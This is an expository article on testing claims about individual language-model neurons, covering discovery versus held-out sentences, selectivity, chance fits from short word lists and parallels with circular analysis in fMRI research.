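# Testing claims about language-model neurons on held-out sentences

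## What a claim about a neuron says and how it is tested

A language model such as GPT-2 is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It contains thousands of small computing units called neurons, and for about a decade researchers have tried to find out what particular neurons respond to. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers examined neurons by hand and reported some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation.

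A claim about a neuron is usually that it responds to a certain kind of word, and the evidence is often a few sentences in which it did. The claim can be true for those sentences without describing how the neuron responds in general.

### Neurons and activations

GPT-2, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) says that the feed-forward parts contain about two thirds of a model's parameters.

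A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward layer. It multiplies each number in the incoming list by a learned weight, adds up the results, adds a learned constant and passes the total through a fixed curve. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation at that token:

activation = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the weights, b the constant and σ the curve. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example without the constant. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The curve is ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A second neuron in the example has a total of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. GPT-2 uses a smoother curve, GELU, defined as σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU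 would turn these totals into roughly 0.50 and −0.004, so a GPT-2 neuron that is "off" often has an activation slightly below zero.

Many newer models have gated neurons, which pass one weighted sum through the curve and multiply the result by another. Their activations can be large and positive or large and negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each gated neuron as two, one for each sign.

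To read a neuron, a researcher runs a sentence through the model and records the neuron's activation at every token. This takes little compute, and repeating it gives practically the same numbers. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at a word depends only on that word and the words before it. The activation at "red" can therefore be quite different in "She bought a red" and "The company was in the red".

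When a model splits a word into several tokens, the neuron has an activation for each one, and the researcher can use the largest, the average or the last. Gurnee and colleagues mention that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. Less common colour words often split too. For example, "magenta" appears as "mag" and "enta" in the test sentences of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Huang and colleagues take the largest activation. With that rule, a word in three pieces has three chances at a high maximum, so comparing long, rare colour words with short, common other words would favour the colour words even if the neuron had nothing to do with colour. Using the last token also has an advantage, because only there has the model processed the whole word. The researcher should choose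 a rule before seeing any results.

### An invented example: looking for a colour neuron

Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron in GPT-2 small, a real model, that responds to colour words. (She, her sentences and her results are invented.) GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*), which makes 36,864 candidates. She fills the gap in "She bought a ___ coat" with ten words, one at a time: red, blue, green, yellow and brown, then long, cheap, warm, new and heavy. For each sentence, she records every neuron's activation at the word in the gap. She wants a neuron whose activation is high on the five colour words and low on the others.

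The ten sentences are her stimulus set, the sentences she shows the model so that she can read the neuron's activations. The colours are target words, the kind of words the neuron is supposed to respond to. The other five words are control words, which are not of that kind but match the targets in other respects. Here, they are also common one-token adjectives that fit the gap. The sentence pattern with the gap is a template. The ten sentences are also the discovery set, because the researcher uses them to find her neuron.

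A held-out set consists of sentences that played no part in finding the neuron, forming the claim about it or setting its threshold. The threshold is the activation above which the researcher counts the neuron as firing. Even a sentence that the researcher tried, found awkward and discarded has played a part, so it can't be included.

Held-out sentences can still share a source (a template, author, generator or body of text) with the discovery set. For example, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how a model matches verbs to subjects. For each task, they select neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluate them on 40 held-out pairs that follow the same templates.

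Her ten sentences vary less than they seem to. Attention runs only backwards, so "coat" has no effect on an activation read at the gap. In effect, she has tested ten words after the same opening, "She bought a".

Control words need as much care as target words. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If all the controls are names of people outside politics, a neuron for anything political will pass the test. If the controls are random words, a neuron for people in general will pass, because few random words are names. Similarly, in the colour test, random controls would let a neuron for adjectives pass. The researcher's five adjectives would exclude that neuron, but not one that responds to anything about how clothes look. To rule that out, she would need "striped" and "shiny" as controls too.

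### Selectivity

To rank the 36,864 neurons she needs a score. Selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to target words than to control words, and a simple version of it is

selectivity = (mean activation on targets − mean activation on controls) / ordinary spread

The ordinary spread is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation over a large sample of everyday text. Without dividing by it, neurons that vary widely on all text would tend to rank highest. Suppose one neuron averages 1.9 on colours and 0.4 on controls, with a spread of 0.5, and another averages 6.0 and 4.5, with a spread of 3. Both differences are 1.5, but the selectivities are 3.0 and 0.5. The correction matters most when the candidates come from different layers. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) report that the variance of neurons differs strikingly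 from layer to layer, and they pass on the advice to put all neurons on a common scale first.

A neuron that fires strongly on "red" but not on the other four colours can still have a high mean, so the individual readings should be checked too. Selectivity also depends on the controls, and a neuron's score may drop a lot if "striped" and "shiny" replace "warm" and "cheap".

### Four claims of rising strength

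Once she has a neuron with a high score, the researcher will probably write that it "responds to colour words". Readers could take that in at least four ways:

- It responds to these colour words in these sentences.
- It responds to colour words in general.
- It responds only to colour words.
- The model uses it for colour words.

The claim about these words in these sentences is narrow but legitimate. The recorded activations are enough to support it, and anyone with the model can check it by running the ten sentences again.

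Testing a claim about colour words in general requires a held-out set of sentences, with colours that were not on the list and openings other than "She bought a". Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 had written descriptions of about 300,000 of the model's neurons in an earlier project. For each description they tested, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. One neuron, described as responding to "color-related words", fired on a sentence about a sky in shades of violet and pink but not on "magenta" in a sentence about a garden.

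They also explain why a description can score well in the earlier project and still be wrong. GPT-4's score came from ten passages per neuron, five with the neuron's top activations and five picked at random. A neuron might fire on "2000" but not on "2001", yet be described as "years 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains it, five random passages will include one about 0.5% of the time, so someone has to write sentences containing "2001" to test the description.

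The underlying error is overfitting. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches chance features of its data as well as the real pattern, so it does well on the old data and worse on new data. Statisticians keep some data back for this reason. In a neuron study, the researcher overfits her claim, while GPT-2 itself does not change. She picks one neuron out of 36,864, words the description to cover the hits, sets the threshold just above the highest control word and perhaps drops a sentence that came out oddly. Each step ties the claim more closely to her ten sentences, and with so many candidates, some neurons will fit a short list by chance.

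The claim that a neuron fires only on colour words implies that it does not fire on any other text, so held-out colour sentences cannot settle it. Testing it requires well-chosen control words and a large amount of ordinary text, to see where else the neuron fires. In a 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors" and "social security", but not to either word outside the term. They found many that distinguished the compound terms from their separate words almost perfectly. When they tested the same neurons on a much wider body of text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

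Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem in 2026 with 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons they selected scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. But when they looked up the passage that activated each neuron most strongly, the phrase was almost never the cause of the activation.

To support the claim that a neuron fires on colour words in general, a high percentage of colour words must make it fire. To support the claim that it fires only on colour words, a high percentage of its firings must fall on colour words. Papers name these two percentages inconsistently, so readers should check the definitions. Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of words, so they call the share of target words that make it fire "recall" and the share of its firings that fall on target words "precision". Huang and colleagues treat the description as a prediction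 about the neuron, and their formulas swap the two names.

Recording a neuron's activations, however many times, cannot show that the model uses the neuron, because a neuron can carry information that no later part of the network uses. To support that claim, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and observe the output. The simplest method is ablation, which means switching the neuron off or fixing its value and seeing how the model's predictions change. Huang and colleagues describe a more targeted test, in which the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation copied from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron alone carries the year, the answer should become 2001.

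Arora and colleagues instead scaled one neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A comparable test for the colour neuron would need a task whose answer depends on a colour. The neuron could pass that test even if the claim "only colour words" were false, because a model may well use one neuron for both colours and something unrelated.

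### Why researchers still study single neurons

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one recognisable property of the input, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common, and the standard explanation is superposition, in which a model has more properties to represent than it has neurons and so has to spread them over shared units. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemanticity widespread and tries to sort each neuron's activations into separate meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) includes a neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic" in 2023 but that turned out to activate for a very mixed set of concepts.

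Polysemanticity is a serious objection to single-neuron claims, especially "only" claims. For this reason, much of the field has moved from neurons to learned substitutes. Researchers train small additional networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to re-express a layer's activity in a larger number of cleaner units, usually called features.

Even so, work on neurons has revived somewhat in 2026. Neurons are part of the model itself and need no extra training, whereas a learned substitute only approximates the model, with some error. Arora and colleagues found that, with a better method for picking out the neurons that matter, they could account for a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons, as compactly as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Darkness Visible* (2026) interprets 27 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small and acknowledges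 that the other 3,040 or so remain opaque.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add a more surprising reason. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of the learned features were close copies of single neurons, including around half of the features active in the later layers. They also measured how coherent a neuron's activating examples are. A neuron scored about as well as a learned feature when judged only on its strongest activations, but its score fell noticeably when they sampled from the whole range. A researcher who looks only at a neuron's strongest examples will therefore tend to see one meaning where a wider sample would show several.

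## The case for a few hand-chosen sentences

Many researchers begin with a handful of sentences they wrote themselves, for good reasons. Carefully matched sentences isolate the effect of one word, a single clear case can show that something exists, and early exploration has to take little effort. Researchers also point out, correctly, that activations contain no measurement noise, but this supports small sets less than it seems to.

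### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two sentences that are identical except for one word or phrase, such as "She bought a red" and "She bought a long". If a neuron's activation is 1.9 at "red" and 0.4 at "long", the change of word must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Two sentences from a newspaper would also differ in topic, length and grammar, and any of these could be the cause.

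*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) relies on the same logic. Activation patching means copying activations from a run on one prompt (the text a model is given to continue) into a run on another, as in the earlier example about years. One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model continues with "Rome". The prompt is in English, names a landmark and needs a location to complete it. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version shows which parts deal with the language. Ablation can't separate these three properties, because switching off a component harms the output if the component matters for any of them.

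However, a pair can't show the effect of anything its two sentences share. Heimersheim and Nanda compare prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. Patching finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, the colour pair can't show whether the neuron needs "She bought a" before the colour. It also can't show which property of "red" matters, since "red" and "long" differ in spelling and frequency as well as meaning. More pairs would help, and a matched set doesn't have to be small. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs per task.

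### One clear case and cheap exploration

One pair of sentences is enough to show that some neuron in GPT-2 distinguishes "red" from "long" after "She bought a". One sentence can also refute a general claim. If a neuron does not activate on "magenta" in one sentence, it does not respond to every colour word in every sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues used a few neurons to show that superposition occurs in a real language model. They chose three neurons from one layer that fired on "social security". Like their other compound-term neurons, these also fired on unrelated phrases, but the sum of the three activations almost perfectly separated "social security" from every other word combination the researchers had observed. A clear example like this establishes that superposition exists, but not how common it is.

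Using a few hand-chosen sentences is practical because a researcher may try many ideas before one looks promising, and writing several hundred controlled sentences for each would waste most of the effort. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate exploratory experiments, which generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test them. They recommend small variations between prompts for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming.

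### Does the absence of noise help?

Chris Olah compares his research on artificial neural networks with neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Neuroscientists can record from only some of a brain's cells, their recordings are noisy, and they eventually lose access to the cells. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron without noise, on any number of stimuli, and can return later to the same unchanged neurons.

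When a language model writes text, the software usually picks each next token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. But the model computes its activations before that step, so repeated readings on the same sentence agree. Neuroscientists repeat a trial many times and average the results to reduce noise. These readings have no noise to average away, so a few might seem to be enough.

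This does show that running the same sentence twice is pointless. But a claim about colour words in general covers sentences the researcher has not run, and the neuron's activation varies across those. Suppose the activation at "red" is 1.9 after "She bought a" and 0.3, 1.2, −0.1 and 0.7 after four other openings (all invented figures). The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.78. If the five openings were a random sample, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, would be

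standard error = standard deviation / √(number of sentences) = 0.78 / √5 ≈ 0.35

Running each sentence a thousand times would leave this uncertainty at 0.35, and only adding more sentences would reduce it. If the researcher had tested only "She bought a", they would have measured exactly 1.9 and had no sign that the average was less than half that. The openings were also chosen by hand rather than at random, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives.

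*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applies this reasoning to circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. Each component has an importance score for each input, but researchers want to know its average score over a population of inputs. Any estimate of that average depends on which inputs they sample. The paper adds that researchers rarely report how uncertain their circuits are.

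The variation can be large enough to change the result. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the circuit a researcher finds can change with a new batch of sentences of the same kind, or when the prompts are rephrased. Their improved search method substantially reduced the variation between batches, so some of it came from the earlier method rather than the model. They attribute the effect of rephrasing to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different phrasings. Single neurons might be more or less stable than circuits, but exact readings don't guarantee a stable conclusion.

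### The " an" neuron

A 2023 study of GPT-2 large shows how much a team can learn from one prompt and what it has to add to that prompt. The team began at a 48-hour hackathon by asking how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the following word, but the model produces one token at a time, so it has to choose the article before it produces that word.

The team had surprising trouble finding a prompt that made the model predict " an" (the token includes the space). They gave up on GPT-2 small and moved to GPT-2 large. The prompt that worked was a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the pear sentence, it predicted other words, such as "up".

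To find where this prediction came from, the team calculated what the model's logits would be if it stopped after each layer. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The gap between the logits for " an" and " a" jumped after the feed-forward part of layer 31.

Next they changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model prefer " a". They copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, first a layer at a time and then, within layer 31, a neuron at a time. They measured how much of the original gap came back:

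recovery = (patched gap − lemon gap) / (apple gap − lemon gap)

A value of 0% means copying had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the gap from the apple run. Copying the whole feed-forward part of layer 31 recovered 49%. Copying neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the layer's other neurons, taken together, added nothing. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, this tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Testing whether it is necessary would require copying from the lemon run into the apple run instead.

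All of this evidence came from two prompts, so the team also tested other text. In an online collection of each neuron's strongest examples, neuron 892 fired most strongly just before " an". The collection had only 20 examples per neuron, so the team also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, though the trend was somewhat noisy. At the highest activations, " an" was always the top prediction. The model predicted " an" only 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times, which helps explain why a suitable prompt was so hard to find.

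The team also examined the neuron's output weights, which determine what it adds to the model's running calculation when it is active. Leaving aside later layers and a final rescaling, its effect on a token's logit is

effect on logit ≈ activation × (output weights · token weights)

The product in brackets depends only on the model's weights, not on any sentence. For neuron 892, the product was higher for " an" than for any other token, and higher than any other neuron's product for " an".

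The jump at layer 31 and the 50% recovery depend on the fruit-tree prompts, but the trend in 10 million tokens and the output weights do not. The team found neuron 892 through the prompt, but searching the weights for " an" would have turned up the same neuron. Someone who distrusted the fruit-tree result would still have good reason to think that this neuron promotes " an". The team said they still could not fully explain how the model anticipates a word like "apple", which is a separate question.

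### Evidence from weights

The team then searched the weights for neurons linked to other tokens. One neuron seemed to match " though", but in the larger body of text its activation did not reliably indicate whether the model would predict that word. The neuron also promoted " however". The team next looked for pairs in which the neuron and token matched each other and little else, and the five best pairs showed strong correlations in text. Researchers can use weights to find a possible claim without writing any sentences by hand, but they still need to check the claim on text.

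A neuron's output weights show what it promotes, but working out from weights what it responds to is harder, because its input depends on everything earlier in the model. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) does this for some neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Some attention heads in that layer spread their attention broadly, so their combined output is roughly a weighted average of the surrounding words. This let Gibson calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise or lower a neuron's activation. For one neuron, "colour", "favour" and "London" had the opposite effect to "color", "favor" and "Texas", which suggests that it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

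The method found hundreds of such neurons. It needs one ordinary passage to set some scaling factors, but it also found neurons that had not fired on that passage. The calculation assumes that the current word is "the" and uses several approximations. It would be difficult to extend to deeper layers, where neurons take input from other neurons as well as from words.

### Sparse probing and the need for follow-up

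Gurnee and colleagues automated the search for promising neurons. They took labelled text, such as passages marked as French or not French, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use only a few neurons, and a probe limited to one neuron has to find the best single candidate. To save time, the researchers first kept the neurons with the largest difference in mean activation between the two classes, much as the colour researcher would. They then scored the probes on held-out text, using a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high:

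F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They did this for more than 100 properties in seven models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Although they used held-out data, they warn that probing results do not support especially strong conclusions without further study of the neurons.

The researchers' follow-up often changed their description of a neuron. Some neurons seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athletes. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of these turned out to respond to anything about the sport, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, yet more than half of its activations were on section titles. A random sample of other text contained too few section titles to lower the score much.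 A few hand-chosen section titles would have exposed the problem, if someone had thought to include them.

Gurnee and colleagues also used ablation, which means switching a neuron off. Switching off one French neuron in the smallest model increased the model's prediction error on French text by 8%, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, switching off one neuron increased the error by only 0.2%. They considered it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responded to only one thing, even if it had passed several checks, because random samples can miss rare triggers.

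### What users of small sets concede

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a recent blog post, describes a small study and is open about its limits. Its author spent about 20 hours looking for influential neurons among the 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B. One experiment paired "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with a version about San Francisco. Copying selected activation differences from the San Francisco run into the Dallas run raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%.

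Under "Epistemic Status", the author says that the results come from one model and a few prompt families, and that the measure used to rank neurons is approximate. The author is fairly confident that small groups of influential neurons exist but less sure how general the finding is. The post also mentions nine failed attempts before this experiment, which readers need to know because each attempt adds a chance of a lucky result.

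The post is less careful about a later test, which made the model prefer "Sacramento" to "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs. It treats this result as a sign of stability, but the runs all used the same two prompts and varied the strength of the intervention, the layers and the number of neurons, so they give little evidence about other sentences.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results do not extend beyond the kinds of prompts used. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, notes that researchers normally test many pairs of prompts rather than rely on a single patch. When a reader asked whether the " an" team had picked their task from several similar ones, a team member replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. The team member conceded, however, that the patching result showed only that the neuron mattered in that particular prompt, which was why they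 had also looked at a larger dataset and the output weights.

Likewise, the colour researcher's ten sentences can give her a candidate neuron and a reason to propose that it responds to colour words in general, but she needs evidence from outside the set to establish that claim.

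## How a small word list produces neurons that fit by chance

Using ten sentences, the colour researcher found a neuron with high activations on five colour words and low activations on five other adjectives. Before interpreting this result, she needs to know how many such neurons the same search would find if no neuron in GPT-2 small responded to colour. With lists this short, it would find well over a hundred.

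### Counting the chance fits

Take a neuron that is indifferent to colour and sort its ten activations from highest to lowest. The neuron looks perfect if the five colour words fill the top five places. If every order is equally likely, a colour word comes first with probability 5/10, another comes second with probability 4/9, and so on:

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6 = 1/252

Counting gives the same result. There are 252 ways to choose five words out of ten, and only one of them picks out the five colours. The model has 36,864 neurons, so we would expect about 146 of them (36,864 / 252) to separate the lists perfectly by chance.

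The expected number of neurons that fit by chance falls quickly as the lists get longer. With ten colours and ten controls, there are 184,756 ways to fill the top half, so the expected number is about 0.2. But a researcher may well allow an exception, and the last column below shows the effect of accepting neurons with at most one colour word outside the top half.

| Words in each list | Chance of a perfect split | Expected perfect neurons | Expected neurons with at most one exception |
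|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 146 | 3,803 |
| 7 | 1 in 3,432 | 11 | 537 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 12 | 1 in 2,704,156 | 0.014 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that every order of the words is equally likely, which is a stronger assumption than that the neuron ignores colour. "New" and "long" are much more common than "yellow", so a neuron that responds to less common words would tend to rank "yellow" above them even if it ignored colour. The calculation also ignores ties, which is reasonable for GPT-2 because GELU rarely gives exactly the same value twice, but a ReLU neuron may output zero for several of the words.

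Neurons in the same layer all take the same 768 numbers as input, so many of them rise and fall together. This doesn't change the expected number of chance fits, which is the sum of each neuron's own probability of fitting, but it does affect how far the actual count is likely to be from 146. If the neurons were independent, the standard deviation would be about 12, and the count would nearly always fall between 110 and 182. If they instead came in 384 groups of 96 identical neurons, an average of 1.5 groups would fit, which is still 146 neurons, but the standard deviation would be about 118. About 22% of word lists would then produce no chance fits and about 20% would produce 288 or more, so finding twice the expected number would be weak evidence that the fits were not due to chance.

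The chance that at least one indifferent neuron fits is never larger than the expected number that fit, even when neurons are correlated. The researcher can therefore keep that chance below 5% by using lists long enough to bring the expected number below 0.05. Eleven words in each list are slightly too few, with an expected number of 0.052, and twelve are enough. With five in each, the order of one neuron's activations can never rule out chance, because even a perfect split, the best possible result, is too weak.

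### Inflated scores

Some neurons may really prefer colour words, and picking the best of them still gives a misleading score. On any ten sentences,

observed selectivity = average selectivity over all suitable sentences + luck of these ten

The readings are exact, so the luck comes from the choice of words and openings. If a neuron's activations vary from word to word by about one ordinary spread, the standard deviation of the luck is √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63 spreads. Luck averages zero over all neurons, but it averages above zero over the ones the researcher picks, because good luck raises a neuron's rank. This is a selection effect, in which picking the best of many candidates inflates their scores on the data used to pick them.

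Suppose 100 neurons all have a true selectivity of 1.0. If the chance errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score on the ten sentences will be about 2.6. The neuron with that score will average 1.0 on new sentences, so the researcher should expect its score to fall even though its preference is real.

Under the same assumptions, if no neuron in the model had any preference, the best of all 36,864 would also score about 2.6, but it would average zero on new sentences. So you can't tell a modest real preference from none by the score on the discovery set. The exact figures would differ in GPT-2, because its activations don't follow a bell curve. Using more words would reduce the inflation. With 50 colours and 50 controls, the best of the 100 neurons would score about 1.5 instead of 2.6.

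Selecting every result above a threshold overstates effects, much as selecting only the best result does. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, imagines a brain-imaging study that compares activity in ten regions with a psychological trait in 20 people. The true correlation is 0.4 in each region. With so few people and a strict significance test, only correlations above 0.6 count as significant, so every significant result overstates the true correlation. In 10,000 simulated tests, the significant correlations averaged 0.69, and the study would miss almost nine of the ten regions. In a real case that Yarkoni cites, correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 in a study of 14 people shrank to −0.28 in a study of 53. He regards the later study as a successful replication of a much smaller effect.

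### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Yarkoni was taking part in a dispute about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from the oxygen in blood. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically at least 40,000, so a neuroscientist has at least as many candidates to choose from as someone searching the neurons in GPT-2 small.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use "circular analysis" and "double dipping" to mean selecting part of the data and then testing the selection on the same data, when the selection can bias the test. They examined 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%). Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been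 small or affected only a side result.

The bias from using test data to choose what to test can also be very large. In one demonstration, researchers used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to pick out voxels that differed between any two conditions, then divided the scans into two halves, one to train a classifier and one to test it. The classifier appeared to recover both the type of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure gave equally good results on random numbers. When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the kind of judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell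 to about 75%, still significantly above chance.

The same thing would happen if a researcher chose a neuron using all her sentences and only then split them into training and test halves, because she would already have used the test sentences to choose the neuron.

Even a correctly chosen region or neuron can lead to a false conclusion. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region correctly by comparing A with D, but in 20 of 100 runs it seemed significantly more active in A than in B, where a sound test would give about five. Similarly, if a researcher chooses a neuron for its scores on red, blue, green, yellow and brown, it will tend to look stronger on those colours than on purple and orange, even if it responds equally to all of them.

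Neuroscientists usually address this problem by selecting on some scanning runs and testing on the others. GPT-2's readings have no noise, so a second run on the same ten sentences would produce exactly the same chance fits. The researcher therefore has to divide the words and sentences instead of the runs.

The dispute began with *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). Some studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. Neither kind of measurement is fully consistent when repeated. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the highest correlation one should expect is √(0.8 × 0.7), just under 0.75, even if the brain activity and the trait correspond perfectly. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations,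 and 53 replied. In 28 papers, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

To show how easily this produces strong correlations, Vul and colleagues compared the prices of 3,315 stocks with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days. They kept the stocks that matched best, which had an average correlation of −0.87.

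In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single test and that the plots which follow only describe its result. Using Vul and colleagues' own survey, they estimated a modest average bias of 0.12. They also found in a simulation that noise alone rarely produces large correlations at typical sample sizes. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called Vul and colleagues' argument overstated and said that their field already knew about the multiple-testing problem. Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples more than the reuse of data.

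In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that even the critics accepted that the correlations were too high. Vul and colleagues accepted a properly corrected search of the whole brain as evidence that a correlation is not zero, but objected to treating the reported figure as its size. They also noted that the typical study had 18 participants, while studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had 12 on average.

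The figure of 0.12 is weak evidence that the inflation was small, because it compares different studies rather than two analyses of the same study. Vul and colleagues knew of only one direct reanalysis, in which the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the variance explained from 66% to 31%. One case cannot show what is typical, but it shows that a real effect can lose half its apparent strength. The colour researcher could use a long enough discovery list, with a correction for 36,864 candidates, to show that a neuron's preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but she would still need new sentences to estimate how strong the preference is.

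### Errors that longer lists do not cure

Longer lists make chance fits rarer, but they don't remove a consistent difference between the two lists. Suppose that one neuron in 200, or 184 in total, responds to word length, and that every colour word is longer than every control word. Those neurons will separate the lists perfectly, whether each has five words or 500. Length is then a confound, a property that varies along with the one the researcher wants to study.

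Frequency, token count, position and topic can all cause the same problem. If the target words come late in their sentences and the control words early, a neuron that tracks position will pass. If the colour sentences are about clothes and the control sentences about engines, a neuron that responds to clothes may already be active when the model reaches the colour word.

The researcher's lists are better than most in these respects. The template fixes the position and the preceding words, all ten words are single tokens, and the colours average 4.6 letters compared with 4.2 for the controls. However, all five colours can also be used as nouns, as in "a bright red", while controls like "cheap" and "heavy" rarely are.

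The test sentences can also introduce a confound. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2019 method that builds artificial sentences around a word or phrase and picks the neurons that respond most. The sentences were often ungrammatical, and Sajjad and colleagues warn that the method may pick neurons that respond to something like repetition.

Editing a list after looking at the activations also makes more neurons fit by chance. Suppose the researcher starts with six colours and six controls and, for each neuron, may drop the colour and the control that fit worst. Of the 924 possible orderings of colours and controls, 37 then leave five colours perfectly separated from five controls. About 1,476 neurons with no real link to colour would look perfect, ten times as many as with fixed lists of five. She would probably find a reason for each omission (perhaps "brown" is also a surname, or "new" is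 too common). The reasons might be good, but she would not have looked for them if the words had fitted. Adding words because they happen to fit has much the same effect.

Her other choices also increase the number of candidates. Each of the 12 layers should contain about 12 chance fits, so she can find a "colour neuron" in whichever layer she thinks most plausible. If she also reads the activation at "coat", which comes after the colour, each neuron can fit at either word and the expected number of fits rises to 293. Accepting neurons that are lowest on colours doubles it again, to 585. If she sets the threshold after seeing the results, she can always place it so that a neuron with a perfect split classifies every discovery word correctly.

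*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes a similar freedom in choosing which stretch of a recording to analyse. In one early paper, the researchers openly stated that they had chosen their time windows after inspecting the waves. More often, according to the article, researchers alternate between looking at the data and testing over several months, and lose track of which came first.

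### Hand-built word lists in text analysis

The best evidence on how much a word list can matter comes from studies of bias in text. Many of these use word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For example, a researcher tests whether a body of text portrays women negatively by measuring how similar the numbers for a list of words about women are to the numbers for a list of unpleasant words.

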